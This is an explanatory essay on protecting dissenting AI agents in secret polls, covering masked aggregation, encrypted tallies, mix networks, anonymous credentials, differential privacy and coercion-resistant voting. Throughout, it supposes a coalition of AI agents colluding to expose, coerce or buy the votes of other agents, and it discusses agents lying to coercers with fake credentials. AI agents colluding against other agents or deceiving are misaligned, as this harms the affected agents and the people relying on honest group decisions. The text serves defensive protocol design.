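A threshold of 35 also means that the poll fails if more than five agents drop out, so six members of the coalition can stop it by going silent, and the protocol has no remedy for that. This is still the better of the two failures, because it is visible and exposes nobody. The larger problem is that the organiser must choose the threshold before knowing how many agents are colluding.

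### Proving that a hidden vote is 0 or 1

Masks also hide cheating. If agent 2 submits 50 instead of 0, the total comes to 52, which three honest voters could not have produced. A careful cheat would be harder to spot. In the poll of 40 agents, where nine outsiders object, a single coalition member could submit 91, which equals −9 modulo 100. The total would then be 0, and the organiser would announce that nobody objected.

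A zero-knowledge proof prevents this by showing that a statement is true without revealing why. Keeler and Smyth give the example of a colour-blind friend with a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. The friend hides the balls and sometimes swaps them before showing them again. Someone who can say every time whether they were swapped soon convinces the friend that the colours differ, but the friend never learns which ball is red.

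In a poll, an agent first publishes a commitment, a sealed version of its vote that it cannot change later. It then proves that the sealed number *v* satisfies *v* × (*v* − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1. It also proves that the masked number it sent contains the same *v*. The organiser rejects any vote without a valid proof, which rules out numbers such as 50 or 91.

Bonawitz and colleagues left such proofs out because in 2017 a single one would have added more overhead than the rest of their protocol. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) makes them much more efficient. It needs three rounds of messages however many participants there are, and each extra participant adds a few milliseconds of work for the server. It proves that a number lies between −*B* and *B* for some chosen limit *B*, but a poll must also rule out negative numbers. Even with a limit of 1, a coalition member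 could submit −1 and cancel one objection, and nine members could cancel all nine.

Two other limits matter more for a poll under attack. *Armadillo* relies on a committee of participants to help unmask the total, and it requires that fewer than a third of them be corrupt. A committee drawn from a group in which 70% collude would almost certainly fail that requirement. Ma and colleagues also prove secrecy only against an organiser that follows the protocol, even if it tries to learn votes from the messages it receives. An organiser that cheats could pair an honest agent's message with a false commitment. If an honest committee member then complained about the mismatch, the complaint would expose that member's share of the key to the agent's vote. Ma and colleagues add that earlier systems claiming both validity checks and secrecy from a cheating organiser have no security proof covering both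 together. These gaps are a reason to look beyond masks when the organiser might itself belong to a large coalition.

### Encrypting votes and opening only the total

Some encryption schemes let anyone add up votes while they are still encrypted. Keeler and Smyth explain one of them, ElGamal, with toy numbers that also work for the three votes above. All arithmetic is modulo 23. The private key is 6, and the public key is 5⁶ = 8. To encrypt a vote *v*, an agent picks a secret random number *r* and posts two numbers, 5ʳ and 5ᵛ × 8ʳ.

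If the three agents pick 3, 5 and 2 as their random numbers, their votes of 1, 0 and 1 become the pairs (10, 7), (20, 16) and (2, 21). The two "yes" votes look different. Working modulo 23 throughout, anyone can multiply the first numbers to get 9 and the second numbers to get 6. Because multiplying powers of 5 adds their exponents, the pair (9, 6) is an encryption of the total. The holder of the private key computes 9⁶, which is 3, and divides 6 by 3 to get 2. Since 2 is 5², the total is two. Real systems use numbers far too large for anyone to work backwards to the private key.

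Designers divide that key among several trustees so that nobody can decrypt a ballot alone. An organiser that joins the coalition sees only encrypted ballots, unless enough trustees join too. The honest trustees must also check what they are decrypting, because a dishonest organiser could give them one agent's ballot and claim it is the total.

Requiring every trustee to take part gives the most secrecy, but one missing trustee can then block the result. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members invent these systems, used three trustees for its 2025 election and needed all of them to decrypt the result. One lost his key, so the association had to void the election (IACR, 2025). Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that the rerun required only two of the three. A failure to decrypt may also be deliberate. When the Swiss canton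 of Basel-City could not count about 2,000 electronic votes in 2026, prosecutors found grounds for an initial suspicion of electoral fraud, according to Swissinfo.

Choosing trustees from among the voters is risky when the coalition is large. If an organiser picks five of the 40 agents at random and any three can decrypt, the coalition of 28 has an 85% chance of controlling at least three. Requiring all five cuts the risk to 15%, but the coalition will then almost certainly hold at least one seat and be able to block the count. Trustees from outside the group look like the better choice, provided they are separate from one another. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira observe in *REACTIVE* that human trustees often press the buttons they are told to press and typically all run the same software, so one corrupt program could leak every share of the key. Five agents running the same model on one company's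 machines would have the same weakness.

The trustees can also cheat while creating the key. Each normally contributes a public key, and everyone multiplies these together to get the key that voters use. Benaloh and colleagues show that in one published scheme, a trustee that waits to see the other contributions can choose its own so that it alone knows the private key for the combined key. The attack works when most trustees are dishonest. It can be prevented by requiring each trustee to commit to its contribution before seeing the others, or to prove that it knows the matching private key.

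Encryption that allows addition also lets the coalition copy a ballot it cannot read. Suppose all 28 members submit copies of one outsider's encrypted vote in place of their own. The published total will be 37 if that outsider objected and nine if it did not. Keeler and Smyth describe the usual defence, ballot weeding, which rejects duplicates and other ballots recognisably related to an earlier one. A coalition can disguise a copy with fresh randomness, so each ballot also needs a proof, tied to the voter's identity, that the voter knows what it contains.

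*Enforcing Winner-Only Disclosure* (Li and Li, 2026) reports how long an encrypted tally takes in a recent system. Li and Li built the system for online organisations whose members have unequal voting weights. Each ballot carries a proof that its hidden value is either zero or exactly the voter's weight. With 1,024 voters, the encrypted tally took 157 seconds, and an outsider could recheck it in 115. The whole process took 28.5 minutes, mostly spent creating the proofs for the ballots. If the time grows roughly in proportion to the number of voters, a poll of 40 agents would take about a minute. The votes stay secret even if any four of the five trustees collude, but this also means that one missing trustee can block the result. The system reveals only which side won, which takes more computation than a plain count.

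### Shuffling the ballots before opening them

A mix network instead opens every ballot, but only after breaking the link between ballots and voters. The agents post encrypted ballots under their names. The first server shuffles the ballots and re-encrypts each one, so that it contains the same vote but looks different. A second server then does the same, and so on. After the last shuffle, trustees decrypt the ballots and anyone can count them.

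One honest server is enough to hide who cast which ballot, as long as it keeps its shuffle secret. The organiser can run all the other servers without learning how an outsider voted. Each server also publishes a zero-knowledge proof that it has not added, removed or altered a ballot. However, an honest shuffle doesn't help if enough trustees secretly decrypt the original ballots, which still have names on them. *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems* (Ali and Murray, 2016) describes an older design that avoids this by having each trustee both shuffle and decrypt. Each ballot has one layer of encryption per trustee, and each trustee removes its own layer and shuffles the ballots before passing them on. All the trustees would have to collude to trace a vote.

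Mix networks can carry rankings, several answers or written comments, which an organiser cannot simply add up. For a yes-or-no question, mix networks reveal more than necessary, so an encrypted total is safer. A separate mix network could carry any comments.

### Checking eligibility without naming the voter

With masks or an encrypted total, the names can stay on the disguised votes, so anyone can easily check who may vote by comparing the names with the register of 40 agents. The register must list every agent's public key, and the organiser must not be able to add keys of its own. Bonawitz and colleagues warn that an organiser could otherwise invent all the other voters in an agent's poll, learn every mask and read the one real vote.

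Names on the ballots reveal who voted. If the coalition treats abstention as a sign of dissent, or if the system collects ballots without names, each voter needs a way to prove that it is eligible without identifying itself. One way is a blind signature, in which the organiser signs a voting token that it cannot see.

A toy version works modulo 33. The organiser signs a number by raising it to the seventh power, and anyone can check a signature by cubing it. An agent chooses the token 5 and disguises it by multiplying it by 2³, which gives 40, or 7. The organiser checks that the agent is on the register and has not already received a signature, then signs the 7 and returns 28. The agent divides by 2 to get 14, which is a valid signature on its token, since 14³ is 5 modulo 33. The organiser has seen only 7 and 28, so it cannot recognise the 5 and the 14 when they arrive with a ballot. (Real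 tokens are long random numbers, which nobody else could guess.)

A dishonest organiser could mark the tokens by using a different signing key for each agent, so every agent must check that it has the same public key as the others. The organiser could also sign extra tokens for the coalition. Observers could then no longer confirm that every vote came from an eligible voter, a property Ali and Murray call eligibility verifiability.

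Anonymous credentials can solve that problem. Each agent attaches to its ballot a zero-knowledge proof that it holds the private key to one of the 40 registered public keys, without showing which. The proof also produces a tag that is always the same for that agent in that poll, so a repeated tag reveals a second ballot from the same agent. The organiser cannot invent voters unless it can tamper with the register. With either method, the ballot must be sent by a route that hides which machine it came from, or the organiser can record its source.

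### Organisers that ask different questions

A dishonest organiser can sometimes read a vote without breaking the cryptography. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows how to do this in federated learning. The server sends the real model to one target and a rigged model to everyone else. The rigged model makes everyone else's updates zero, so the sum of all the updates is the target's update. The attack works with any number of participants, even if the aggregation is perfect.

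In a poll, the organiser could send the real question to one outsider, the target, and send the other 11 a question to which they would certainly answer "no". Once the organiser subtracts the coalition's votes, the remaining total is the target's answer. An absurd question might arouse suspicion, but the organiser may not need one. In the fruit-bowl experiment by Bito and colleagues, changing one sentence about the ballot shifted how several models voted. Pasquini and colleagues also built a subtler attack, which isolated the target's updates for a tiny part of the model, such as two of its millions of parameters. It revealed with more than 96% accuracy whether the target's data contained a chosen kind of example, and the participants would have had little chance of noticing.

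They propose two main countermeasures. The agents can sign a copy of the question they received, exchange the copies and refuse to vote if any differ. Or each pair can calculate its mask from its shared secret and the exact text of the question, so that if the organiser sends different texts, the masks no longer cancel and the total is meaningless. The second method adds no extra round of messages. Both rely on a trustworthy register of keys, since an organiser that could forge signatures could make it look as if the agents had all received the same question. A later survey, *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), still lists the attack as a threat and recommends checking that everyone received the same input.

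Agents need a broader check than the one Pasquini and colleagues had in mind. An organiser that also controls the agents' instructions or memories can change those while keeping the question the same. The check should therefore cover everything the organiser supplies for the poll. It cannot cover each agent's private memories, because those are supposed to differ, so anyone who can edit them can evade the check.

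The organiser can also announce a false total. *Distributed HDMM* (2025) notes that aggregation through a single server typically keeps the inputs confidential but does not guarantee a correct result if the server is corrupt. *NFSA* (2026) describes a system in which participants publish commitments to their inputs, anyone can combine these into a commitment to the sum, and the server must prove that its announced total matches. Another system binds signatures into the masks so that the server cannot forge a participant's input.

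An organiser might also leave out votes it dislikes and claim that those agents dropped out. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) addresses this by having the server fix the list of keys in advance and by using signed messages to record who was included. Its guarantees hold only if the registration phase was honest. In a poll of agents, the register is therefore the first thing to protect, and the organiser should not be the only one keeping it.

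These protocols hide each vote from the organiser, but they put no limit on what anyone can infer from a correct total.

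## Publishing a result that does not expose the dissenters

Even an accurate count can expose dissenters once the organiser publishes it. In the poll of 40 agents, which had nine "yes" votes, the coalition can subtract its own votes and work out that each of the 12 outsiders has a 75% chance of being a dissenter. If all 12 had objected, the coalition would know how each of them voted. When there is only one outsider, subtraction always reveals that agent's vote.

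Jamroga, Roenne and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risk-Limiting Tallies* that a voting system can pass the usual test of ballot secrecy even when every vote goes to one candidate and the attacker therefore knows how everyone voted. The test checks whether an attacker can tell if two voters have swapped votes, and a swap changes nothing when both voted alike. They add that the risk of an extreme result can itself intimidate people. A voter who is ordered to support a very unpopular candidate may obey for fear that the published count for that candidate will otherwise be zero, which would reveal the disobedience. A coalition could put the same pressure on an agent by ordering it to tick a reason that nobody else is likely to choose.

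The coalition's subtraction gives the right answer only if its members vote as agreed. If two of the 28 secretly vote "yes", the total rises to 11 and the coalition wrongly concludes that 11 of the 12 outsiders object. The two defectors remain undetected, but the three outsiders with no objection come under more suspicion. The coalition could be certain that some of its own members had defected only if the total were 13 or more.

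### Separate counts for each model family

An organiser might want to count objections by model family to see whether they come mainly from one. Each family has ten agents, but seven of them belong to the coalition. The coalition can subtract its own members' votes from each family's count and learn how many of the three outsiders objected.

As with the comments that the coalition sorted by style, all three outsiders in at least one family must have objected, and the four counts are certain to expose them. If the agents without objections are spread at random across the families, the counts have a 51% chance of exposing six or more of the nine dissenters.

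Withholding one family's count does not help if the organiser publishes the other three and the overall total, because anyone can work it out by subtraction. Overlapping breakdowns, such as one by model family and another by task, can allow similar calculations even when each looks harmless by itself.

### How vote buyers use small counts

Political scientists have found that people exploit small published counts in real elections. *Small Aggregates, Big Manipulation* (Rueda, 2017) explains why vote buying survives in Colombia despite the secret ballot. Brokers, the middlemen who buy votes for a party, make later payments depend on the published results. A broker cannot see how anyone voted but can see whether a group produced the votes it was paid for, and this makes voters comply only if the group is small.

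Small polling stations tend to be in rural places that differ from cities in many other ways, so simply comparing them with large stations would prove little. Rueda used a rule that changes station size for reasons unrelated to vote buying. Colombia publishes results for each polling station and caps most stations at 400 registered voters, as Rueda and Ruiz explain in *Political Agency, Election Quality, and Corruption* (2020). A place with 400 voters needs one station, while a place with 401 needs two, with about 200 voters each. The two places should otherwise be much alike.

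Liu and Xu (2023), in *Tutorial for IV (STATA)*, reproduce one of Rueda's main estimates from 4,352 observations in 1,098 municipalities. Citizens reported less vote buying where polling stations were larger, with a coefficient of −0.68 in a simple comparison. The coefficient is −0.98 (95% confidence interval −1.26 to −0.70) when the estimate uses only the differences in size that the cap predicts.

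Studies of this type have a mixed record. Lal, Lockhart and colleagues (2023), in *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?*, reran 70 of them and found that the second kind of estimate was typically 3.4 times as large as the first. They suspect that many of the supposed natural experiments are flawed. Rueda's second estimate is only about 1.5 times the first, and the cap predicts the actual size of polling stations very well, so the study looks like one of the sounder ones. Its data are a bigger worry, because official reports capture a tiny and perhaps unrepresentative share of vote buying. Rueda and Ruiz counted 0.027 reports per 1,000 people in the elections of 2003 and 2007, although about 16% of people in a survey said that someone had offered them a bribe for their vote.

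Research in other countries supports the same conclusion but allows a second explanation. Bowles, Larreguy and Woller (2020) found that fewer voters per polling station improved the incumbents' results in Uganda. *How Turnout Buying Depends Upon the Party's Capacity to Monitor Brokers*, published by Political Science Now, reports that extra polling stations in Mexico raised turnout and the vote for two large parties. In both countries, parties may have used the counts to check on their brokers as well as, or instead of, the voters. Rueda's own tests favour the explanation that parties monitor voters. The distinction matters little for a poll of agents, because in both cases somebody uses a small count to check whether a group did as it was told.

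There is also a case for publishing detailed counts. Rueda, Grossman and Ge (2025), in *Do More Disaggregated Electoral Results Deter Aggregation Fraud?*, compared 123 low- and middle-income countries and found fewer counting irregularities where governments published finer results. A large increase in detail was associated with a drop in irregularities equal to 56% of the average level, and the study found no sign that politicians turned to vote buying or violence instead. These are correlations, and the researchers acknowledge that honest governments may be more willing to publish details. The likely mechanism is that local observers can check their own station's figures, which makes the total harder to alter. The organiser of an agent poll can get that benefit without publishing a breakdown, because the cryptographic proofs described earlier let anyone check the overall total.

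This evidence is about people, so it doesn't show that agents would respond to rewards or threats aimed at a whole group. But the coalition needs to watch only 12 outsiders, while a broker in Colombia was trying to learn something from the combined votes of up to 400 people.

### Asking the same question again

Suppose the organiser repeats the poll a week later while one outsider is offline, and the "yes" total falls from nine to eight. If nobody else has changed its vote, the missing agent must have objected. The coalition may also be able to cause such an absence by keeping a chosen agent busy with a long task on polling day.

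Random variation in the agents' answers gives the target some protection. If each of the other 11 outsiders has a 5% chance of answering differently the second time, at least one of them will do so in about 43% of repeats. This protection weakens if the coalition can arrange several repeats and average the results.

The simplest defence is to ask each question once and keep to that answer until the rule being voted on changes. A reworded question should count as a repeat, because "Do you object to the rule?" and "Should we drop the rule?" will get nearly the same votes. When a repeat is unavoidable, the organiser should wait until many agents have joined or left, so that the difference between the two results can't be traced to a single agent.

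### Predicting how a copy will vote

The coalition can also try to forecast an outsider's vote before the poll opens. It can put the question to its own copies of the outsider's model many times and use the rate at which they object as its forecast.

Even a mediocre forecast of how each outsider will vote can help the coalition identify objectors when combined with the total. Suppose the total implies a 75% chance that any given outsider objected, and the forecasts are right 70% of the time. The probability then rises to 88% for an agent forecast to object and falls to 56% for one forecast not to.

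The accuracy of such forecasts probably depends on the model. Smith and colleagues had 12 models answer each of about 5,000 prompts 50 times. WizardLM-2-8x22B's texts were very similar across runs, while GPT-4's varied most. All 12 models are now old, and the researchers compared wording, which is only a rough guide to votes because differently worded answers can both end in "I object" and similar ones can reach opposite conclusions.

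The coalition's main difficulty is that it lacks the outsider's instructions and memories, which can matter more than the model. In the conformity experiments by YS, the agents that opposed a policy differed from those that favoured it mainly in the beliefs their instructions gave them, so a copy without those instructions could not have distinguished the two groups. In Ni and Zou's tests, one small model rarely gave in to a wrong majority when it could see its own earlier answer, but nearly always did when the researchers hid that answer. A forecaster without the earlier answer would usually have predicted the agent's response incorrectly.

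Forecasts should therefore work best when an objection follows from the model's general outlook, for instance if a rule requires agents to mislead customers, and worst when the objection comes from an agent's own experience, such as the payroll agent's six-hour wait for approval. An organiser can make forecasting harder by keeping each agent's instructions and memories from the others, and by not telling agents which model the others run. Neither precaution helps much once the agents have worked together for months and discussed their tasks openly.

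### Publishing less

A common safeguard is a minimum group size, where the organiser publishes no count for any group smaller than, say, ten. The breakdown by model family would meet that minimum and still expose at least three dissenters. The protection depends on how many agents in the group are outside the coalition, which the organiser doesn't know. If it wants at least ten outsiders behind every count and fears that 70% of the agents are colluding, each group needs 34 members. In a poll of 40, the organiser can then publish only a single total. Groups of 34 are large enough only if the coalition is spread evenly across them.

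A minimum size also doesn't protect voters outside the colluding group if they all vote the same way. The organiser could withhold extreme results, but if everyone knows the rule, they will know that a withheld result was extreme.

A better option is to publish only whether the number of objections reached a threshold fixed in advance. Suppose the threshold is five, and the coalition initially treats every number of objecting outsiders from zero to 12 as equally likely. When it learns that at least five object, its average suspicion rises from 50% to 71%. It stays at 71% even if all 12 object, whereas an exact total would expose them all. A higher threshold protects them less well. Passing a threshold of eight would raise suspicion to 83%, and passing one of 12 would expose all the outsiders.

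Another advantage of a low threshold is that the coalition can't find out how far the number of objectors exceeds it. The coalition can test for numbers below the threshold by casting "yes" votes of its own. With three such votes, for example, the poll passes if as few as two outsiders object. But the coalition can't cast negative votes, so it can't test for six, seven or eight objectors, however often the organiser repeats the poll.

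The group also learns less, but it may still learn the most important part. An agent that believes it is alone finds out that at least four others share its objection. The organiser must still count the votes without learning the exact total, as in Li and Li's winner-only system, because a dishonest organiser could pass the total to the coalition.

Jamroga and colleagues suggest opening only some of the ballots. The organiser shuffles the encrypted ballots and opens them one at a time in random order. After each one, a statistical test estimates the chance that the leading side has actually lost. The organiser stops when that risk falls below a preset limit, such as 5%, and leaves the remaining ballots sealed. A voter under pressure can then say that the vote it was ordered to cast is among the unopened ones. If the result is close, the organiser would have to open nearly all the ballots,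 so the researchers include the option of switching to another method of finding the winner.

In a small poll, this helps less than the threshold does. Suppose all 12 outsiders object and the organiser opens 20 of the 40 ballots, six of which are "yes". Starting from the same assumption as before, the coalition would estimate a probability of about 86% that any given outsider objected. If its members could also check which of their own ballots were among the 20, they would know that all six opened outsider ballots were objections, and the estimate would rise to about 94%.

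### Adding noise to the total

Differential privacy takes a different approach. The organiser adds a small random number to the total, so that nobody can be sure what any one vote contributed. A setting called epsilon controls the strength of the protection. With an epsilon of 0.5, no published result can be more than 1.65 times as likely if an agent votes "yes" as it would be if that agent voted "no". (The factor is *e* to the power of 0.5.)

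For a count of votes, the noise can be a random whole number, either zero, positive or negative, with each nonzero value 0.61 times as likely as the value one step closer to zero. Its standard deviation is about 2.8 votes. The published total is right about a quarter of the time, within two votes 72% of the time, and wrong by five or more about 10% of the time.

Suppose the coalition already knows how all but one of the outsiders voted. Of those 11, eight objected, and the coalition thinks there is a 50% chance that the remaining outsider did too. An exact total would reveal that outsider's vote. If the organiser instead publishes a noisy total of 11, the true total could be nine with noise of +2 or eight with noise of +3. Noise of +2 is 1.65 times as likely as noise of +3, so the coalition's estimate that the remaining outsider objected rises to 62%. No other published total could raise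 it further.

Every further poll on the same question weakens the protection, because the epsilons add up. After two polls, suspicion can rise from 50% to 73%, and after ten it can reach 99%. Organisers therefore set a limit on the total epsilon and stop polling when they reach it. Republishing the old noisy figure does not weaken the protection further.

The noise protects nobody if the coalition knows its value, and an organiser that adds it alone knows the exact total. Several trustees can each add encrypted noise instead, but if only one of three is honest, that trustee's noise must be enough by itself. All three must therefore add the full amount, which raises the standard deviation of the combined noise to 4.8 votes. The trustees also need to prove that they drew their numbers fairly, since otherwise a dishonest trustee could falsify the total and blame chance.

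The table compares how strongly the coalition would suspect each outsider, on average, under four ways of publishing the result. As before, the coalition starts by treating every number of objectors from zero to 12 as equally likely.

| What the organiser publishes | Nine outsiders object | All 12 object |
|---|---|---|
| Exact total | 75% | 100% |
| Whether at least five object | 71% | 71% |
| Half the ballots, with five or six "yes" votes respectively | 78% | 86% |
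| Noisy total, if the noise happens to be zero | 71% | 87% |

When nine outsiders object, the four methods give similar figures, and a cleverer method would not do much better. If a result shows the group that objections are common, the coalition learns this too, and it knows that none of the objections came from its own members. The methods differ mainly in how well they protect the outsiders when nearly all of them object.

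### Why copies weaken the guarantee

The noisy total in the table raises the coalition's suspicion of an agent from 50% to 71%, although differential privacy was supposed to limit it to 62%. That limit holds only if the coalition treats the outsiders' votes as independent. Here the coalition doesn't, because it didn't know at first whether the rule was popular. Each sign that other agents dislike the rule therefore makes it more likely that this agent does too.

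In *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011), Kifer and Machanavajjhala argued that no method can guarantee both privacy and useful results without assumptions about how the data were generated. Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn from one agent's own record, but that is not enough if other records carry traces of the same information.

In the extreme case, five copies always vote alike and the coalition knows it. Whether they object changes the total by five votes instead of one, so the published result could be up to about 12 times (1.65⁵) as likely if they objected as if they didn't. The coalition's suspicion of all five could then rise from 50% to 92%. In the poll of 40, each family has three outsiders, and if those three always agree, the limit is 82%.

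Extra noise could restore the 62% limit, but with five identical voters this would require an epsilon of 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of about 14 votes. That is more than the number of outsiders, so the published total would be nearly useless.

The original guarantee still has some value to a copy. If the other four have already voted, its own vote can change the odds by a factor of at most 1.65, so answering honestly adds little to the coalition's suspicion of it. Abstaining wouldn't protect it much, because the coalition could infer its opinion from the other four votes.

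For a group of 40 with a possible coalition of 28, asking a single threshold question once looks safer than publishing a noisy count. Noise suits polls with hundreds of voters outside the coalition, where an error of three votes hardly matters. Even then, the organiser should choose epsilon according to the largest set of copies likely to vote alike.

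## Preventing agents from proving or selling their votes

A vote buyer wants proof that the seller voted as agreed. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) gives three reasons why vote markets usually fail. Buying votes is generally a crime, a secret ballot lets the seller take the money and vote as it likes, and the seller cannot be sure that the buyer will pay. Threats also depend on proof. A coalition that orders an outsider to vote "no" must be able to tell whether the outsider obeyed, or it will punish agents that did.

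It is unclear what would persuade an AI agent to sell its vote. Another agent could offer it computing time, help with a task or a favourable review, but the research on vote buying is about people, so it doesn't show how readily agents would accept.

Agents that prove how they voted can do harm even when nobody pays them. In the poll of 40 agents, suppose the three outsiders without an objection try to avoid suspicion by proving that they voted "no". The coalition then knows that the other nine outsiders are the objectors. Proof would also let the coalition check how its own members voted. The voting system therefore has to prevent agents from proving their votes, even if they want to.

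### How encryption produces a receipt

Early designers of electronic voting deliberately gave out receipts, which, as Ali and Murray recount, let voters check that their own vote was on a public board. Tuinstra and Benaloh (1994), in *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections*, pointed out that every verifiable protocol at the time also let voters prove to others how they had voted, which a polling booth does not. They proposed the first protocols meant to prevent this. Such protocols are easy to get wrong, though. Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2005), in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, report that later researchers found that the 1994 scheme still let voters prove their votes, and that another designer found the same flaw in his own system.

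In the earlier ElGamal example, the random number an agent uses to encrypt its vote can serve as a receipt. Agent 2 voted "no" using the random number 5 and posted the pair (20, 16). A buyer who learns that number can check that a "no" gives (20, 16) and a "yes" gives (20, 11), so the agent must have voted "no". The agent cannot pretend to have used a different random number, because only 5 produces a first value of 20.

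*BeleniosRF* (Chaidos, Cortier and colleagues, 2016) describes this weakness in Helios, an online voting system that the International Association for Cryptologic Research has used to elect its board. The designers of Helios recommend it only where coercion is unlikely. An agent can also prove a vote that is hidden behind masks by giving the buyer its private key and its own private mask. The buyer can then strip the masks from the number the agent sent, and the published commitment to the vote keeps the agent from lying.

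### What an agent's records could prove

Human voters can use a phone to make their own receipts, meaning proof of how they voted. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (Gat, 2026) cites a former Israeli minister who posted a video of her husband in the polling booth and wrote that she had required him to film his vote. An agent doesn't need a camera, because running it already creates records. The research on receipts doesn't cover these records, so we can only infer how much they would be worth to a vote buyer.

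A transcript from the agent itself is probably weak evidence of how it voted, because a language model can easily write a convincing record of a vote it never cast. The same text is much better evidence if the buyer copies it from the operator's storage, where the agent could not have edited it.

A log of everything the agent wrote, signed by the company hosting the model, is stronger evidence because nobody can change it later without invalidating the signature. The buyer would still need to know that the log is complete, since an agent that voted "no" in one session might have voted again in another.

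An agent could also let the buyer rerun its decision. With the same model, instructions, memories and random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices), the second run should produce the same vote. If the seed also determined the random number used in the encryption, the rerun would produce the same encrypted ballot, which the buyer could look for on the public board. Hosted models often give slightly different outputs even with identical settings, so the rerun may not match. But the agent's instructions and memories would still give the coalition information that its copies lacked when they tried to forecast the vote.

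An agent could best prove how it voted by running entirely inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. This proof, called an attestation, can cover the agent's vote and also confirm that the agent had no way to vote elsewhere. Human voters couldn't prove as much, because they could always have done something else when nobody was looking.

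Whether a defence works therefore depends heavily on who is asking for proof. Fellow agents mostly see what an outsider chooses to show them, while the outsider's operator can read its memory directly.

### Letting a second party re-encrypt the ballot

A receipt based on random numbers stops working if somebody else adds randomness that the voter doesn't know. Suppose a server receives agent 2's pair (20, 16) and picks the secret number 4. It multiplies 20 by 5⁴ and 16 by 8⁴, which gives (11, 9) modulo 23, and posts this new pair instead of the original. The new pair still contains a "no", but its random number is now 5 + 4 = 9. The agent knows only the 5, so it can no longer show a buyer what the posted ballot contains.

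A dishonest server could replace the vote while claiming to re-encrypt it. BeleniosRF, the system that Chaidos and colleagues built, prevents this by having the agent sign its encrypted ballot. The server can adapt this kind of signature to a re-encrypted version of the same vote but not to a different vote. The agent then uses its own public key to check the signature on the posted ballot. The agent doesn't have to deceive anyone or vote twice, which makes this the easiest of the defences to use.

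The agent does need a private connection to the server. Chaidos and colleagues assume that the attacker is not permanently listening in. Other agents usually can't monitor the connection that way, but an operator can. If the operator's log shows the agent sealing a "yes", the signature strengthens the evidence, because it guarantees that the posted ballot contains the same vote.

The server must also keep its random number secret. An organiser who runs the server and belongs to the coalition can reveal the 4 and restore the receipt. Passing each ballot through several servers, as in a mix network, should help. In the basic version of BeleniosRF, an official called the registrar creates the agents' signing keys, so the registrar and the server could together change votes without anyone noticing. Chaidos and colleagues suggest letting voters create their own keys instead, although that makes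 it easier to sell a key, as the markets described below show.

### Giving the coercer a fake credential

Re-encryption does not help an agent that has to surrender its voting key. Juels and colleagues designed a system in which the agent can hand over a fake key instead. At registration, each voter privately receives a random secret called a credential. The registrar publishes each voter's name next to an encrypted copy of that voter's credential.

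To vote, an agent sends an encrypted vote and a freshly encrypted copy of its credential through a channel that hides the sender. Officials shuffle the ballots and the published list, then test whether each ballot's credential matches one on the list, without revealing any credentials. They count only the ballots that match.

Suppose the coalition demands an outsider's credential, and the outsider hands over a random fake. The coalition can cast a "no" with it and will see the ballot appear on the board, but the officials later discard that ballot. The outsider votes "yes" with its real credential. Because the shuffle separates ballots from names, the coalition can't tell which ballots the officials discarded. The coalition does learn how many ballots had invalid credentials, so Juels and colleagues suggest that other people add invalid ballots as cover.

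The system is slow for large elections because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of voters. This hardly matters for a small poll. With 60 ballots and 40 registered agents, comparing every ballot with every other ballot and with every listed credential takes about 4,200 tests.

Keeping the credential secret matters more. Juels and colleagues assume that no attacker interferes with registration, that voters erase any electronic record of it, and that the coercer does not continuously watch the voter or monitor the voter's hard drive. These conditions may well hold when the coercer is a coalition of other agents. An agent can also remember a long random string more reliably than a person can. But if the agent's operator can read its memory, the operator can find the real credential and recognise the fake.

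The defence also requires the agent to lie. Chaidos and colleagues doubt that ordinary people could manage this, partly because of the technical skill it takes. AI agents have the skill, but developers train many of them to be honest. An agent that admits giving a fake credential loses its protection. It might be safer for the voting software to store the real credential and automatically give a fake to anyone who asks for the credential. The agent would then need a private way to use the real one.

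### Voting again

Estonia uses a simpler defence in its internet elections. Voters can vote online as often as they like, and only the last vote counts, so someone who votes under pressure can change their vote later. This works only if the voter has a private moment after the coercer has gone, so a coercer can defeat it by waiting until just before the deadline. Split-second timing is much easier for software than for a person watching the voter.

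The coercer must also be unable to see that the voter has voted again. Li and Pournaras (2026), in *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, note that re-voting in Estonia can be visible. They designed a system for groups whose members can pass their votes to one another. It keeps every choice encrypted until a set time, so that a coercer cannot tell whether a second submission changed the first. But it then publishes the individual choices under pseudonyms so that anyone can check the count. A buyer who knows an agent's pseudonym could wait until then to pay, which makes the system a poor fit for a poll meant to protect dissenters.

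Loki, a 2024 voting protocol, was meant to protect voters from last-minute coercion without giving them a secret to store. It keeps a public record for each voter, containing the voter's own encrypted ballots, any that a coercer cast and some "noise" ballots that a server adds as cover. The voter's only secret is which of these ballots it cast freely. Each new ballot includes an encrypted list of the freely cast ballots' positions in the record. If the list is correct, the server treats the new ballot as genuine. Otherwise it treats the ballot as coerced and keeps the last genuine vote.

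Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias (2026), in *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion*, found that a coercer can often guess the list. In Estonia's 2021 local elections, about 95% of online voters voted only once. If Loki's server added noise ballots at the same rate, about 84% of voters would have at most two entries in their record. For someone who has cast at most one of two ballots freely, the correct list can only be "none", "the first" or "the second". A coercer who casts three ballots, one with each list, would succeed about 80% of the time, and a single guess would work about 27% of the time.

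A correct guess also locks the voter out. The server adds the coercer's ballot to its list of genuine ones, so the voter's own list is now wrong and the server rejects the voter's later votes, even those cast in private before the deadline.

Agents' voting behavior would probably be easier to guess than that of Estonian voters. An agent that follows a standard procedure may vote exactly once, and a coalition can watch copies of its model to see when and how often they vote.

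Loki can also reveal whether a voter obeyed an order to abstain. A voter who cast a ballot would have at least two in the record at the end. If the record contains just one, it must be the server's noise, so the voter abstained.

Qiao and colleagues then prove that last-minute coercion is a problem for a broad class of systems in which the last valid ballot counts and the voter shares no secret with the authorities. Without a secret agreed in advance, the authorities cannot reliably tell the voter from the coercer. The coercer can therefore vote last if earlier ballots are easy to replace, or vote first if they are hard to replace, so that the voter struggles to override the coercer's ballot.

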